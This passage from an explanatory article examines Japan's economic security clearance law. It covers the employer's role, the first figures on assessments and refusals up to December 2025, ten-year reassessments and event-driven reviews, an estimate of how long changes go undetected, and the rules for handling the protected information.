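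The boundary is unclear enough to concern employers too. *重要経済安保情報保護活用法のガイドライン及びQ&Aの公表* (上田, 松本 and colleagues, 2025), a law firm newsletter, is devoted to employment questions such as which personnel decisions count as misuse. An employer might also question applicants about their debts or relatives before anyone applies for clearance, to try to predict the result. Article 16 would not directly prevent this, because it covers only what the government has told the employer.

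Employees would be freer to refuse vetting if their contracts guaranteed them equivalent work at the same pay afterwards. The Act does not require this. In Canada, Hydro One and its union agreed on a similar arrangement for employees who failed a legally required check.

### The first figures

By the end of 2025 no company had received approval, so no company employee had been assessed. Agencies had requested 217 investigations of their own officials and completed 18 assessments. They had little reason to hurry, because until mid-May 2026 they could let selected officials, but not company staff, handle the information without an assessment.

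Only three officials refused an assessment, compared with the 217 requests. Most officials may have been willing, or they may have felt unable to refuse. The number is a poor guide to what company employees will do.

The only mishandling of personal data in the Cabinet Office's report involved one of the people who had refused. In September 2025 an official at the nuclear regulator misread the standards and included that person on a list sent to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office warned all the agencies concerned, and a member of the advisory council asked the government to confirm that the person had suffered no disadvantage.

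Council members also wanted to know why no company had taken part. They suggested looking at whether companies knew about the system, whether they found the security requirements too burdensome, and whether agencies had any information they wanted to share. Some industries are preparing. In March 2026, for example, the telecommunications research company KDDI Research published *我が国におけるセキュリティ・クリアランス法制の動向*, a briefing for network operators on what the Act would require of them. The government's published figures stop at December 2025, so they do not show whether companies have joined since.

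### Ten years between assessments

An employee who will continue the secret work after ten years needs a new assessment. Clearances under the 2013 secrets law last only five years. If another agency needs to clear the same person within the ten years, it can reuse the Cabinet Office's investigation, but this does not restart the ten-year period.

An agency must open an early, event-driven review if it concludes that a reported change casts doubt on a person's clearance and it still needs them to do the work. The person must stop handling the information immediately and consent to the new assessment. Not every report leads to a review; for example, someone who marries a foreign national must report it, but the agency may decide that the marriage raises no concern.

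If every check were certain to find a change, the change would go unnoticed for an average of five years on the Japanese schedule and six months with yearly checks. If each check had a 50% chance of finding it, the averages would rise to 15 years and 18 months, respectively.

Japan relies on reports to shorten this delay. If a share r of changes comes to light immediately through reports and the rest wait for a scheduled check:

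mean delay = (1 − r) × mean delay with ten-yearly checks alone

On average, checks every ten years alone take ten times as long to detect a change as yearly checks. For the Japanese system to match yearly checks with no reporting, reports would therefore have to reveal 90% of changes immediately.

An employer may learn of debts that lead to a court order seizing wages, since it receives the order. It is much less likely to learn of a hidden job like Linwei Ding's at a Chinese company, although the Japanese rules would probably have required him to report it as a major change in foreign ties.

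Companies must report changes they notice, but the Cabinet Office does not expect them to watch cleared employees constantly. The standards also do not provide for automated record searches between assessments, which the United States uses. This protects employees' privacy but makes the system depend heavily on their honesty and on what managers happen to see.

The Act partly compensates by restricting how the information is handled. Employees may use it only in approved rooms, without phones or cameras, and on computers with no internet connection. Companies must log printing and copying to portable drives, and inspect stored documents at least once a year. Even so, a member of the advisory council warned in 2026 that small groups of cleared staff could become careless over time and develop their own informal rules. The member recommended security checks suited to each workplace.
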